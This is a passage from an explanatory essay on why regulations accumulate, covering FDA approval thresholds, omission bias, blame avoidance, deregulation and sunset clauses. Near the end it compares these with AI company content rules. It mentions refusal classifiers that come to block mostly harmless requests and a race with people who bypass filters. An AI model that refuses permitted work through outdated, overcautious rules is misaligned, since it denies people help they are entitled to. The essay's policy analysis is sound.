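They assume that a drug either helps by a fixed amount or doesn't help and has side effects, with even odds before the trial. The trial produces a score that averages 0 for a useless drug and d for a good one, where d grows with the number of patients. The FDA approves the drug if its score exceeds a cut-off. Approving a useless drug costs each patient c₁ in side effects, and rejecting a good one costs each patient c₂ in untreated disease. For a trial of a given size, the best choice is

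cut-off = d/2 − ln(c₂/c₁)/d

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. A deadlier disease raises c₂ and lowers the cut-off, so more drugs pass. A larger trial leads to fewer mistakes, but it exposes more people to the drug if it is useless and delays its release if it works. Montazerhodjat and Lo therefore choose the trial size and the cut-off together.

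Both costs come from American data on death and disability and are measured on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The cost of side effects, c₁, is 0.07 for every drug.

| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of untreated disease, c₂ | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Patients in each half of the trial | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Best cut-off (conventional: 1.96) | 0.587 | 2.252 |
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 27.9% | 1.2% |
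| Chance of approving a good drug | 98.8% | 98.2% |

For pancreatic cancer, c₂ is about ten times c₁ and d is about 2.8. The severity of the disease lowers the cut-off from the halfway point of 1.4 to about 0.6. At that cut-off, a useless drug has a more than one in four chance of approval, which patients should accept because they have so little to lose. Prostate cancer already has good treatments, so a new drug has less to add and the conventional standard is slightly too lax. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best chance of approving a useless drug at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

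The conventional standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 paper and too lax for the other five. All 25 are leading causes of death, however, and including milder diseases would shift the balance towards "too lax".

Tabarrok cites the paper to support the blame argument, but it does so only partly. Fear of blame should make the FDA too strict everywhere, or at least not too lax for diabetes and breast cancer, which are among the five diseases. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, the conventional figures came from manufacturing, where inspectors used them to test product quality. A single number borrowed from another field will be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. Blame may help to explain why nobody has changed it for pancreatic cancer, but the calculation can't show that.

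The percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working rather than 50%, the acceptable chance of approving a useless one rises to 51.2%. If only one candidate in five works, the same formulas give roughly 7%, still well above 2.5%. The FDA's standard can also be much stricter than 2.5%, because it has traditionally asked for at least two successful trials, as *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes. A useless drug would pass two independent trials only about once in 1,600 attempts.

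In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can use earlier evidence about a drug. But the first design method the guidance proposes starts from a fixed chance of approving a useless drug, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

### Why doing nothing feels safer

Officials may judge harmful approvals more severely than harmful delays because most people judge actions more severely than omissions. In 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children. Anyone who wanted only to keep their child alive would accept a vaccine that killed up to 9 in 10,000. Most people set a much lower limit. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) recounts that those who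 were reluctant accepted about 5 on average, and some would accept no deaths from the vaccine. This preference for harmful inaction over less harmful action is called omission bias.

The vaccination result is disputed. *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* argues that the early studies had not convincingly shown any general reluctance to vaccinate, and in its own survey a clear majority chose the vaccine. But *Nudging Immunity* reports an experiment in which people who showed more omission bias in an imaginary scenario were less likely to take up a free flu vaccine.

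The evidence about blame is stronger. In another early experiment, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Ten of the 33 participants thought it worse to recommend it, and none thought it worse to stay silent. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the experiment with 313 people and found the same pattern. A meta-analysis of 21 samples, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), found a moderate effect of about 0.45 standard deviations. The effect was larger for blame than for people's own decisions, though there were some signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. Even an unbiased official may therefore delay a drug, because the public will blame the official more for harm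 caused by approving it than for harm caused by delaying it.

Omission bias favours whatever happens when nobody acts, which isn't always a restriction. When Ritov and Baron told people that keeping things as they were required action and that change would happen by itself, people preferred the change. Before 1962, when drugs went on sale unless the FDA objected, the same bias would have favoured letting them through. Once a drug is on the market, the bias favours leaving it there, because withdrawing it requires action. Baron and Ritov also found a separate preference for the existing state of affairs, but like inertia, it protects lax rules too. These biases can explain why restrictions stay in place but not why they grow, because adding a restriction is both an action and a change.

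The way politicians respond to blame helps explain growth. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, the political scientist Kent Weaver (1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. In elections for American state governors, for example, incumbents lose a good deal of support when unemployment rises but gain little when it falls.

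Two of the strategies Weaver describes fit the history of the FDA. In quiet times, politicians keep risky questions off the agenda, so nobody has to vote on loosening a rule. When opinion turns strongly one way, they join the popular side. After thalidomide, a vote against the 1962 amendments would have been hard to explain to voters, even for a senator who doubted the new test of effectiveness. AIDS activists later made delay just as hard to defend, and the rules loosened.

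## Whether government rules accumulate

The FDA tightened its rules after thalidomide and loosened them under pressure from people with AIDS, but one agency's history can't show whether government rules in general accumulate. Scholars have argued about that for decades, and they don't all use the word "ratchet" in the same sense.

### Crises, scandals and disasters

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that wars and depressions leave the American government permanently larger. The government takes on new powers in an emergency and later gives up only some of them, partly because the public has got used to them. The top rate of federal income tax, for example, was 7% in 1915, 77% in 1918 and 25% in 1925. Congress reversed about three quarters of the wartime increase, but the rate was still more than three times its 1915 level.

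Higgs's ratchet is therefore compatible with much loosening. It is also hard to test, because government was growing in peacetime too and nobody knows how large it would have become without the crises.

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described a narrower process in *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of protective regulation and the inspectors who enforce it. After a scandal, legislators write strict, detailed rules to stop the worst companies, and the rules also bind companies that were behaving well. Removing such rules later is slow. In *Mozart and the Red Queen*, a law review article on the growth of regulation, Ruhl and Salzman (2003) retell how California officials tried to pare down the rules on canning, some of which dated from 1925. Experts and officials spent a year on a new version, the industry fought for changes, the agency's lawyers rewrote the text, and health groups joined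 in. After three years, one official said they had hardly got any further and that the agency almost tried to avoid changing rules.

The work alone was enough to keep the old rules in place, so fear of blame plays no obvious part here. Bardach and Kagan describe a weak ratchet, since they also thought that regulation could slip back "an occasional notch or two" when opposition was intense.

In May 2010, Robin Hanson argued that rules must end up strict if they tighten after disasters and never loosen in calm periods. Econlib (2010) compared this with the economist George Stigler's joke that anyone who never misses a plane is spending too much time at the airport. In both cases, the drawbacks of avoiding every mishap outweigh the benefits.

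Hanson's argument leaves out the effect of the rules on disasters. If each disaster leads to a new rule, rules accumulate more slowly the more disasters they prevent. Suppose a disaster happens once every 10 years on average. If every new rule halves the frequency of disasters, the first comes after about 10 years, the second about 20 years later and the third about 40 years after that, so it takes roughly 70 years to add three rules. If the rules have no effect, the same 70 years bring about seven.

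The Incidental Economist objected that lobbying, weak enforcement and new technology loosen rules in practice, and gave finance as an example. Later events in finance support the objection. Congress tightened bank regulation in 2010, after the financial crisis, but in 2018 it raised the asset threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Banks had lobbied for the change, and the years without a crisis made it easier to defend.

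### What the counts measure

People who think that regulation only grows often cite page counts. Ruhl and Salzman report that the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the US agency rules in force, grew from just under 60,000 pages in 1970 to 134,723 in 1998. But the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, shrank from 73,258 pages in 1980 to 50,616 in 1988, under Ronald Reagan.

The Register is the worse measure because agencies have to publish repeals there too, so a burst of deregulation can make it longer. The Code shrinks when a rule is repealed, but its length is a poor measure of how strict the remaining rules are. Counting rules can also mislead, since an agency can merge two rules into one without changing what anyone has to do. Counting acts of parliament or Congress is no better, because it misses the regulations written to carry them out. The Affordable Care Act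 of 2010 is a single act of 906 pages, but agencies added about 10,000 pages of regulations to implement it.

Allowing more freedom can require more text than a total ban. Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach (2023) point out in their research review, *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations*, that many countries that decriminalised abortion wrote detailed rules on when it is legal.

Hinterleitner and colleagues prefer a measure that doesn't depend on how long the laws are. Researchers list the problems a government might address in a policy area, such as the environment, along one side of a grid, and the tools it might use, such as bans, taxes and subsidies, along the other. They then calculate what share of the grid the country's laws fill. Italy's environmental laws filled 5% of the grid in 1976 and 37% in 2018. Across 21 rich countries, the average share grew fivefold between 1976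 and 2020.

This is good evidence of accumulation, because a repeal would empty part of the grid. But the measure doesn't capture strictness. If Italy doubled the amount of a pollutant that factories may release, the grid would look the same. Environmental policy also started from almost nothing in the 1970s, so some of the growth was governments catching up with problems they had neglected.

The same research found that the resources for carrying out these policies had hardly grown. If capacity stays constant while the number of policies grows fivefold, the average capacity per policy falls to a fifth of what it was. Some rules may therefore have weakened in practice while the total grew, as The Incidental Economist's point about enforcement suggests.

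A ratchet should also produce growth in steps, each following an incident. Hinterleitner and colleagues say the timing of policy growth is poorly understood. German asylum policy grew mainly during crises, whereas successive social movements did much to expand American government in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Why repeal is rare

Governments seldom abolish policies, according to Hinterleitner and colleagues, because each policy creates beneficiaries who organise to defend it. Ruhl and Salzman add that officials and politicians get credit for new initiatives but rarely for removing old rules.

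In the United States, an agency has to justify repealing a rule, just as it has to justify adopting one. If the agency does nothing, the rule stays in force unless it has an expiry date. In 1981, the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had not adequately explained its change of mind and sent the decision back.

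A simpler cause may be that people don't think of removing things. Hinterleitner and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were asked to improve something tended to look for things to add, even when taking something away would have worked better. Rules could accumulate for this reason even if nobody blamed anyone.

### How long individual rules last

Individual rules can change constantly even as the total number grows. *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2016) traced 183 rules from three American agencies. The agencies had revised 73% of them at least once and made 462 revisions in all. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had revised nearly 90% of its rules, and the other two agencies slightly more than half of theirs.

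These figures show that agencies do revise their rules after writing them, but the revisions can tighten or loosen the rules. In one "correction", the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) changed "should" to "shall" in a safety rule for concrete construction, which apparently turned advice into a legal duty. But about a third of OSHA's revisions were stays or extensions, which usually give companies more time to comply.

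Growth may also slow by itself. In *Limits to Bureaucratic Growth* (1998), the sociologist Martin Schulz found that a large American university added rules more slowly as its total number of rules grew. A likely reason is that existing rules already covered many of the problems that would otherwise have prompted new ones.

Rules are most vulnerable soon after they are adopted, especially when another party takes power. Febrizio and Liu of George Washington University found that 227 of the 3,375 final rules agencies published in roughly the first 100 days of four presidencies, or about 7%, delayed a rule's effective date or compliance deadline. *Regulation in Transition* (Noll and Revesz, 2019) shows that the first Trump administration used such delays far more than its predecessors. The administration also made more use of the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel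 a recent rule by simple majority if the president agrees. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, complained that Congress had taken days to repeal rules that agencies had taken years to write.

Congress can use the Congressional Review Act to restore restrictions as well as remove them. In 2021, Democrats used it to cancel a Trump-era rule that had loosened limits on methane from oil and gas wells. But the Act applies only to recent rules, so a restriction that survives the first change of government becomes much harder to remove.

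### Does procedure make rules too slow to change?

An American agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before adopting the final version. Courts, presidents and Congress have added other requirements, such as longer justifications and cost-benefit analyses. Many legal scholars believe these requirements have made rule-making so slow that agencies avoid it, and they call this "ossification". Repealing a rule requires the same procedure, so ossification could also explain why outdated rules survive.

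*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examines the claim at the Interior Department, whose responsibilities range from national parks and endangered species to mining and relations with Native American tribes. The study matches the 2,792 proposals the department published for comment between 1950 and 1990 with any final rules that followed. The department's main agencies existed throughout that period, so earlier and later years can be compared. If ossification set in during the mid-1970s, as proponents of the thesis said, the department should have issued fewer rules after 1975, abandoned more proposals and taken longer to finish the rest.

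| | Up to 1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules proposed and adopted per year | Baseline (from 1955) | Over 50% more |
| Proposals that led to a final rule | About 89% | About 88% |
| Final rules adopted within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final rules adopted within a year | About 90% | About 65% |

Only the prediction about delay came true, and even in the later period most rules took less than a year. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for ossification as a widespread problem was relatively weak.

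The rise in volume is a poor guide to how easy rule-making was, because Congress had also given the department more to do. After the Endangered Species Act of 1973, the Fish and Wildlife Service had to decide which species to protect, and its output grew by more than 170%, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs adopted 36% fewer rules than before. Proposals can also change substantially before they become final rules. A more recent analysis on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog found that only about 19% of the individual obligations in the Interior Department's proposals reached the final rule in recognisable form, compared with 57% at the Treasury.

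In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012), who admitted that he was not a neutral observer, objected that Yackee and Yackee had started measuring too late, since agencies do much of the work before they publish a proposal. An earlier study of 90 EPA rules had found that the stage before the proposal took about four years on average and the stage after it about a year and a half. Pierce applied the same ratio to the Interior Department and suggested that most of its rules took six to eight years in total. The comparison is weak because the EPA rules set limits on toxic air pollution, while the Interior Department's included such things as hunting regulations.

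Pierce's better objection is that ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules. Agencies adopt about 100 rules a year that the White House considers economically significant, and an average that also includes thousands of routine rules can hide what happens to them. Pierce acknowledged that nobody had studied a large sample of the important rules.

Even if Pierce is right, slow procedure is another form of inertia, which preserves lax rules as well as strict ones. OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a rule between 1981 and 2010, and experts quoted in Safety+Health's *Unmaking a rule* expected reversing one to take just as long. Most of OSHA's limits on workers' exposure to chemicals date from the early 1970s, and in 1992 a federal appeals court threw out the agency's attempt to update hundreds of them at once.

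### How the United States deregulated its airlines

The best counterexample to the claim that government rules only accumulate is the economic deregulation that began in the 1970s. Since 1938, the Civil Aeronautics Board had decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares, and it had not let in any new major airlines. In 1978, Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act, which phased out these controls and abolished the board at the end of 1984. Congress loosened similar controls on trucks and railways in 1980.

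The harm done by the airline rules was unusually easy to see. The board had no power over flights within a single state, and airlines in California and Texas charged about half the board's fares for similar distances elsewhere. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the comparison at hearings in 1975, when inflation had made voters angry about prices. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to head the board. Kahn let airlines cut fares and enter new routes, so Congress could see some of the results before it voted to change the law.

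Most airlines opposed deregulation at first, as did their unions, but it went ahead, so organised beneficiaries can't always protect their rules. In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk attribute the result largely to broad agreement among economists and to politicians competing for credit for the reform. Politicians can therefore gain from removing a restriction when many voters pay for it and someone can tell those voters how much.

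Ruhl and Salzman consider deregulation on this scale an exception. They note that Reagan, despite his reputation as a deregulator, ended only four regulatory programs in eight years.

### Do protective rules behave differently?

When Congress let airlines set their own fares and choose their routes, it kept the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules in force, as the blame argument would predict. If a deregulated airline goes bankrupt, its staff and shareholders suffer, but if a plane crashes after Congress has relaxed the maintenance rules, people die and there is an inquiry.

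Government spending on regulation shows a similar split. Hinterleitner and colleagues reproduce figures for the United States from 1960 to 2003. Spending on economic regulation rose modestly over that period, while spending on social regulation, which includes health, safety and the environment, grew about tenfold. That fits a ratchet for protective rules, but it may also be that people want more protection as they get richer.

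Protective rules sometimes loosen, even when the danger is obvious. By 1975, 47 states required all motorcyclists to wear helmets, because Congress had threatened to withhold highway money from states without such a law. Congress dropped the threat in 1976 after motorcyclists campaigned against it, and within a few years about half the states had repealed or weakened their laws. Motorcyclists were organised and knew exactly what they lost under the rule. Legislators could also avoid blame more easily because the main victims would be riders who had chosen not to wear a helmet.

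By that reasoning, an AI company should find it easier to loosen restrictions on content that mainly puts the user at risk than on help with hacking, where the victims are strangers who accepted no risk. ChatGPT's adult mode is a partial exception because much of the opposition concerned minors, who can't consent as adults can.

### What carries over to AI companies

An AI company can change its own rules without a legislative majority, a comment period or an explanation that would satisfy a court. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules and retrained the filter within two months of releasing Fable 5. Slow procedure is rarely the reason a company keeps a restriction that is no longer useful, so the research on ossification explains little about AI refusals unless a government writes the restriction into law.

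The lack of such a procedure also has a drawback for users. American law gives people the right to petition an agency to repeal a rule, and courts can overturn a rule that the agency hasn't properly justified. The programmer with the old server can complain to an AI company about its ban on exploits, but he has no right to an explanation and may not be able to find out which rule blocked him.

Rules also accumulate for reasons unrelated to procedure. Employees of an AI company, like officials, may get more credit for adding a safeguard than for removing one, and they are as likely as anyone else to overlook removal as an option. Ruhl and Salzman also describe a race in which companies find a loophole, the regulator closes it with a more detailed rule, and the companies look for another. AI companies are in a similar race with people who try to bypass their filters. The classifier Anthropic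 added in June 2026 was a response to one such bypass. If attackers move on to new methods, an old classifier may catch little except harmless requests, and nobody will notice unless the company keeps testing whether it still stops attacks.

The problems with counting government rules also apply to AI content rules. Anthropic's revised biology rules were probably longer than the old ones because they added detailed exemptions, but they blocked far fewer requests. Anyone judging strictness by length would have thought Anthropic had tightened them.

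Rival AI models can show users what a restriction withholds, as the cheap flights in California and Texas did for passengers. If one model refuses a request, the user can try it on another. The comparison is most persuasive for satire or pictures, where people can judge the other model's answer themselves. It is less useful for exploits, because a working program shows the benefit to the programmer but not how many thieves got the same help.

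## Sunset clauses: what happens when rules expire by default

Outdated government rules can survive by default because repealing them takes so much work. A sunset clause reverses this default by ending a law or rule on a set date unless it is renewed. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the rule, even if its opponents do nothing.

Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, and James Madison objected that lobbying before each deadline would cause instability (Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government, had an early American sunset clause. It expired in March 1801, at the end of John Adams's presidency, without a vote to repeal it.

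### Who has to act

A little algebra shows when the default matters. Let V be the value to the legislature of keeping a rule for another ten years, which is negative if the rule does more harm than good. Let C be the cost of getting any bill passed, in time and political favours. If the rule is permanent, the legislature ends it only if

V < −C

If the rule has a sunset clause, the legislature keeps it only if

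V > C

Suppose C, the cost of passing a bill, is $10 million. A rule that does $4 million more harm than good survives if it is permanent, because repealing it would cost more than it saves, but lapses if it has a sunset clause. A rule that does $4 million more good than harm also lapses under a sunset clause, because renewing it would cost more than it is worth. If a rule's net benefit or harm exceeds $10 million, the default doesn't change whether it survives, although the legislature has to spend another $10 million each time it renews a good one.

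Sunset clauses are most useful when lawmakers are likely to have misjudged a rule when they wrote it. Gersen recommends them for newly recognised risks, because lawmakers know little about these when they first act. Omission bias may also make a legislator who wouldn't dare vote for repeal willing to let a rule expire.

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule but leaves the rule in force meanwhile. Opponents still have to win a vote to end it, and if the reviewer misses the deadline, the rule continues. The EU's AI Act contains review duties of this kind. Lawmakers can also tie a rule's expiry to an event instead of a date. Google did not set such an expiry when it limited Gemini's answers for particular elections.

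### The state laws of the 1970s

Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976. The campaign group Common Cause promoted the idea as a way to control a growing bureaucracy, and 36 states had adopted it by 1982, according to a survey cited in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022). Most of these laws set end dates for agencies, such as the boards that license dentists or barbers, rather than for individual rules.

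The Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) describes how the process works in Texas. An agency first evaluates itself. The staff of a sunset commission then analyse the agency's performance, its costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. The agency closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it.

Few agencies close after a sunset review. In *Sunset Legislation in the States*, Baugus and Bose (2015) collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly from the preceding decade.

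| State | Boards or laws reviewed | Ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Eight other states | 105 | 8 | 8% |

The overall share is 21%, but it falls to 11% without Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Four of the 11 states ended nothing. Some closures changed little. Maryland, for example, abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, and put a committee of the nursing board in charge of them.

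Baugus and Bose think legislatures keep sunset laws mainly because the laws give them bargaining power. Most state legislators work part-time, so agencies tend to drift towards what the governor wants. Few people would believe a threat to cut a whole department's budget over one small board, but a sunset date lets the legislature threaten that board alone. Texas made the threat credible when it let its dental board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted. In a small sample of 15 review reports, seven boards or laws survived with significant changes and five survived largely unchanged.

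The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University that favours free markets, published the study. Its views might have led it to emphasise closures, so the study's low figures are fairly credible. The evidence for the bargaining theory is thinner, consisting largely of remarks by legislators and the weakness of other explanations. Baugus and Bose had expected politicians to use the deadlines to extract donations and favours. They found few signs of this in the makeup of the review committees, but they did not examine donations.

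If the theory is right, sunset dates can make rules stricter as well as looser. A legislature that thinks a licensing board is too lenient can demand tougher rules in return for renewal.

### Did sunset laws make states richer?

Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, claim much larger effects. They used state data from 1963 to 2022 and distinguished three types of sunset. Agency-based sunsets end agencies, rule-based sunsets end individual regulations, and executive-led sunsets let the governor decide which expiring rules to keep.

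They used two methods. The first, difference-in-differences, compares how incomes changed in states that adopted a sunset law with how they changed over the same years in states that had not. The second, synthetic control, combines several other states into a weighted average whose incomes closely tracked the adopting state's before the law, and measures how far the two diverge afterward.

| Type of sunset | Estimated effect on yearly economic output per person |
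|---|---|
| Agency-based | 27–60% higher |
| Rule-based, Tennessee | About $3,000 higher |
| Rule-based, New Hampshire and Utah | Higher, but possibly by chance |
| Executive-led, Idaho | Too recent to judge |

The agency-based estimates are too large to believe. A 27% gain within ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would more than double the usual American rate. A Nevada study that Baugus and Bose cite put the savings from sunset reviews in Texas at $784 million over 27 years, or less than $2 a year for each Texan. The reviews cost only $29 million, so they may well have been worthwhile, but savings of that size can't explain such a large gain in growth.

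The comparison states are a likely source of the problem. Most states adopted sunset laws within about six years, and only three never had one, so few were left for comparison. Several adopters, including Texas, Alaska and Louisiana, also produced oil, whose price rose sharply in the late 1970s. In a summary published by the Archbridge Institute, Quandt acknowledges that the average effect is meaningfully smaller without the poorly matched states, and that some groups of adopters show smaller or negative effects.

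Tennessee's result is more plausible, and its law is unusually strict. Regulations there expire within about a year unless the legislature renews them, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. But with only one state, it is hard to separate the law's effects from those of other events at the time. General Motors, for instance, had opened a large car factory there the year before the law took effect.

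Both researchers work for organizations with a stake in the subject. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes sunset laws. The institute's *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024) also argues that people should be able to challenge a rule in court if its costs exceed its benefits. Jones works for Vulcan Technologies, which sells software for reviewing regulations. These affiliations don't make their results wrong, but earlier studies found no gain in efficiency. One that Baugus and Bose describe found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

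### The assault weapons ban and the Patriot Act

In 1994, Congress banned the manufacture and sale to civilians of certain semi-automatic guns and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. It set the ban to expire after ten years and told the attorney general to study its effect on crime. Researchers reporting to the Justice Department in 2004 could not clearly credit the ban with any of the recent fall in gun violence, partly because guns and magazines made before the ban remained legal and millions of the magazines were still in circulation. The ban therefore reached its deadline before it could have had its full effect.

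In March 2004, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend the federal assault weapons ban as part of a bill about lawsuits against gun makers, but then rejected the whole bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but the House of Representatives never voted on one, and the ban expired that September. Because the ban had a sunset clause, its opponents only had to prevent a vote in one house. Repealing a permanent ban would have required majorities in both houses and the president's signature.

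Sixteen sections of the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress first extended them for a few weeks at a time, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two new deadlines. It extended those two, together with a related power from a 2004 law, several more times. All three lapsed in March 2020, when Congress and the president couldn't agree on another extension.

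The difference probably has a lot to do with blame. Gun owners were well organised and knew what they had lost under the ban, and nobody could easily trace a particular shooting to a legislator who let the ban lapse. If Congress had let the surveillance powers lapse in 2005 and another attack had followed, voters would have known whom to blame. A sunset clause removes the advantage that inertia gives an existing rule, but legislators who are afraid to let the rule go will still vote to renew it.

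However, even security laws sometimes expire. In 2007, Canada's House of Commons voted against extending two anti-terrorism powers, preventive arrest and compulsory questioning. Parliament restored both in 2013, but this required a new law, so the sunset clause had at least made the government argue for them again.

### The health department's SUNSET rule

A 1980 US law requires agencies to review rules that significantly affect many small businesses within ten years of adopting them. The Department of Health and Human Services had often failed to do so, and the rules stayed in force anyway. In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the department issued the SUNSET rule (Securing Updated and Necessary Statutory Evaluations Timely), which would have made most of its regulations expire unless it assessed them on schedule.

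The department had about 18,000 regulations, covering such things as food, medicines and health insurance for the poor. Officials would have had five years to assess those that were already old. If two thirds of the total had been due in that period, they would have had to assess nearly ten every working day. Critics feared that useful regulations would lapse because nobody had assessed them in time, and in March 2021 a California county and several health and advocacy groups sued.

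The Biden administration postponed the rule and then withdrew it in May 2022, before any regulation had expired under it. The deadlines were meant to pressure the department, but the department was able to remove them itself. Congress could have made them harder to remove by writing them into law, but it would also have had to fund enough staff to carry out the assessments.

### Routine renewals and missing data

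Renewal can become a formality. In 2006, only 13 members of the British House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005, which let the government restrict the movements of suspects who had not been convicted. A committee later spent 32 minutes debating whether to keep the law that replaced it for another five years. That left little time to examine five years of evidence, though a short debate isn't always a bad one. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) describes these debates as part of a wider pattern of hurried and poorly attended reviews.

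Lawmakers often have little evidence to examine. Molloy and colleagues cite a study of US congressional debates on counter-terrorism laws, which found that legislators largely relied on incomplete and sometimes misleading information, partly because they had never asked for better. A sunset clause gives lawmakers time to learn how a law works, but they won't learn much unless someone collects data from the start.

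The people who most want a rule to continue may also dominate the renewal process. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) points out that a deadline formally puts the burden of proof on a rule's supporters, but also gives them advance notice that they need to organise. These supporters usually include the agency that runs the programme, specialists in the field and the groups that benefit. Officials who want fewer rules in general rarely have allies who care as much about one particular rule. According to a 1990 survey, 12 states that gave up sunset reviews blamed intensive lobbying, as well as the cost and the small number of agencies closed.

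People may also favour a restriction merely because it already exists. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about a policy that would let security officers use physical force when interrogating terrorism suspects. When the policy was new, 59% approved it. When it was already in force and about to expire, 75% approved an extension, even though they were told nothing about whether it had worked. Approval was similar whether the policy had been in force for six months or five years. Some participants may have assumed that the government wouldn't propose extending a policy that had failed. Under either explanation, an existing rule has a better chance of approval than a new one, even if it expires by default.

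Temporary laws do often end, though. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov found that temporary laws in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, rose from 3.5% of all new laws in the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.4% in the 19th, elected in 2013. Most of the temporary laws in the study had expired. Anti-terrorism laws, by contrast, hardly ever lapse, according to an international study that Molloy and colleagues cite. One possible reason for the difference is that many ordinary temporary laws deal with problems that go away by themselves.

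Bar-Siman-Tov also found that the Knesset's practice had little to do with the usual academic justification for temporary laws, which is that they let legislators try a policy, measure its results and then decide whether to keep it. If nobody measures a law's effects before it expires, legislators have no more evidence for deciding whether to pass a similar law next time.

### Laws that pass only because they are temporary

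A sunset clause can make a restriction easier to adopt. Suppose a law would burden its opponents equally every year, and they give each year 5% less weight than the one before. The first ten years then account for about 40% of the total burden of a permanent law. Opponents who accept a ten-year version may think they are accepting only that 40%, but they will bear the full burden if renewal turns out to be automatic.

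Temporary laws seem to pass more easily in the US Congress. Underhill and Ayres describe a study of 1,025 randomly chosen bills from 2007 to 2009, in which 13% of bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. The time limit may not be the cause, because Congress often puts time limits in spending and tax bills that it has strong reasons to pass anyway.

Underhill and Ayres tested the effect directly in an experiment on 1,639 American adults. Each person read about one proposed law on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The laws were liberal, conservative or neutral. Some had no end date, some would expire after five years unless Congress renewed them, and some would expire after five years unless the health department certified that they had worked.

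Neither kind of sunset clause raised support overall. Both raised support for the conservative laws, such as longer sentences for drug possession, mainly among liberals. Conservatives did not become more willing to accept liberal laws. The researchers call this a "sucker" effect, because only one side compromised. The finding for liberals alone is tentative because the study was too small for reliable comparisons within each political group. The participants were also paid online volunteers, not legislators. But the overall result is good evidence that a sunset clause doesn't automatically win people over.

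The Israeli experiments suggest that a temporary policy attracts support mainly as a compromise, when people can compare it with something harsher. When Motsenok and colleagues asked people about a single version of the interrogation policy, they approved the temporary and permanent versions about equally often. But about 11% of those who rejected one version accepted a shorter one when it was offered next. In another experiment, participants could reject the policy, approve it permanently or choose among three time limits. About 44% chose a time limit, 18% chose permanent approval and 39% rejected the policy.

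Israeli governments sometimes pass temporary laws to get past disagreements among their own members, according to Shomrim's *The political turmoil*. *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit, 2019) argues that winning over opponents should never be the only reason for a sunset clause. That seems too strict if the law really will expire, since a short trial of a disputed rule can be a fair compromise. But if renewal is a formality, the clause misleads the people who voted for the law because of it.

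### When expiry is credible

An end date is credible if everyone concerned believes the rule will lapse unless its supporters make a good enough case. The Archbridge summary recommends requiring a vote for every renewal and ruling out automatic extensions. Voting on rules separately also helps, because legislators who have to renew a hundred at once will probably keep the bad ones to save the good ones. Idaho's legislature used to renew all the state's regulations in one yearly bill. In 2019, it adjourned without passing the bill, so the rules expired and the governor alone chose which ones to reissue.

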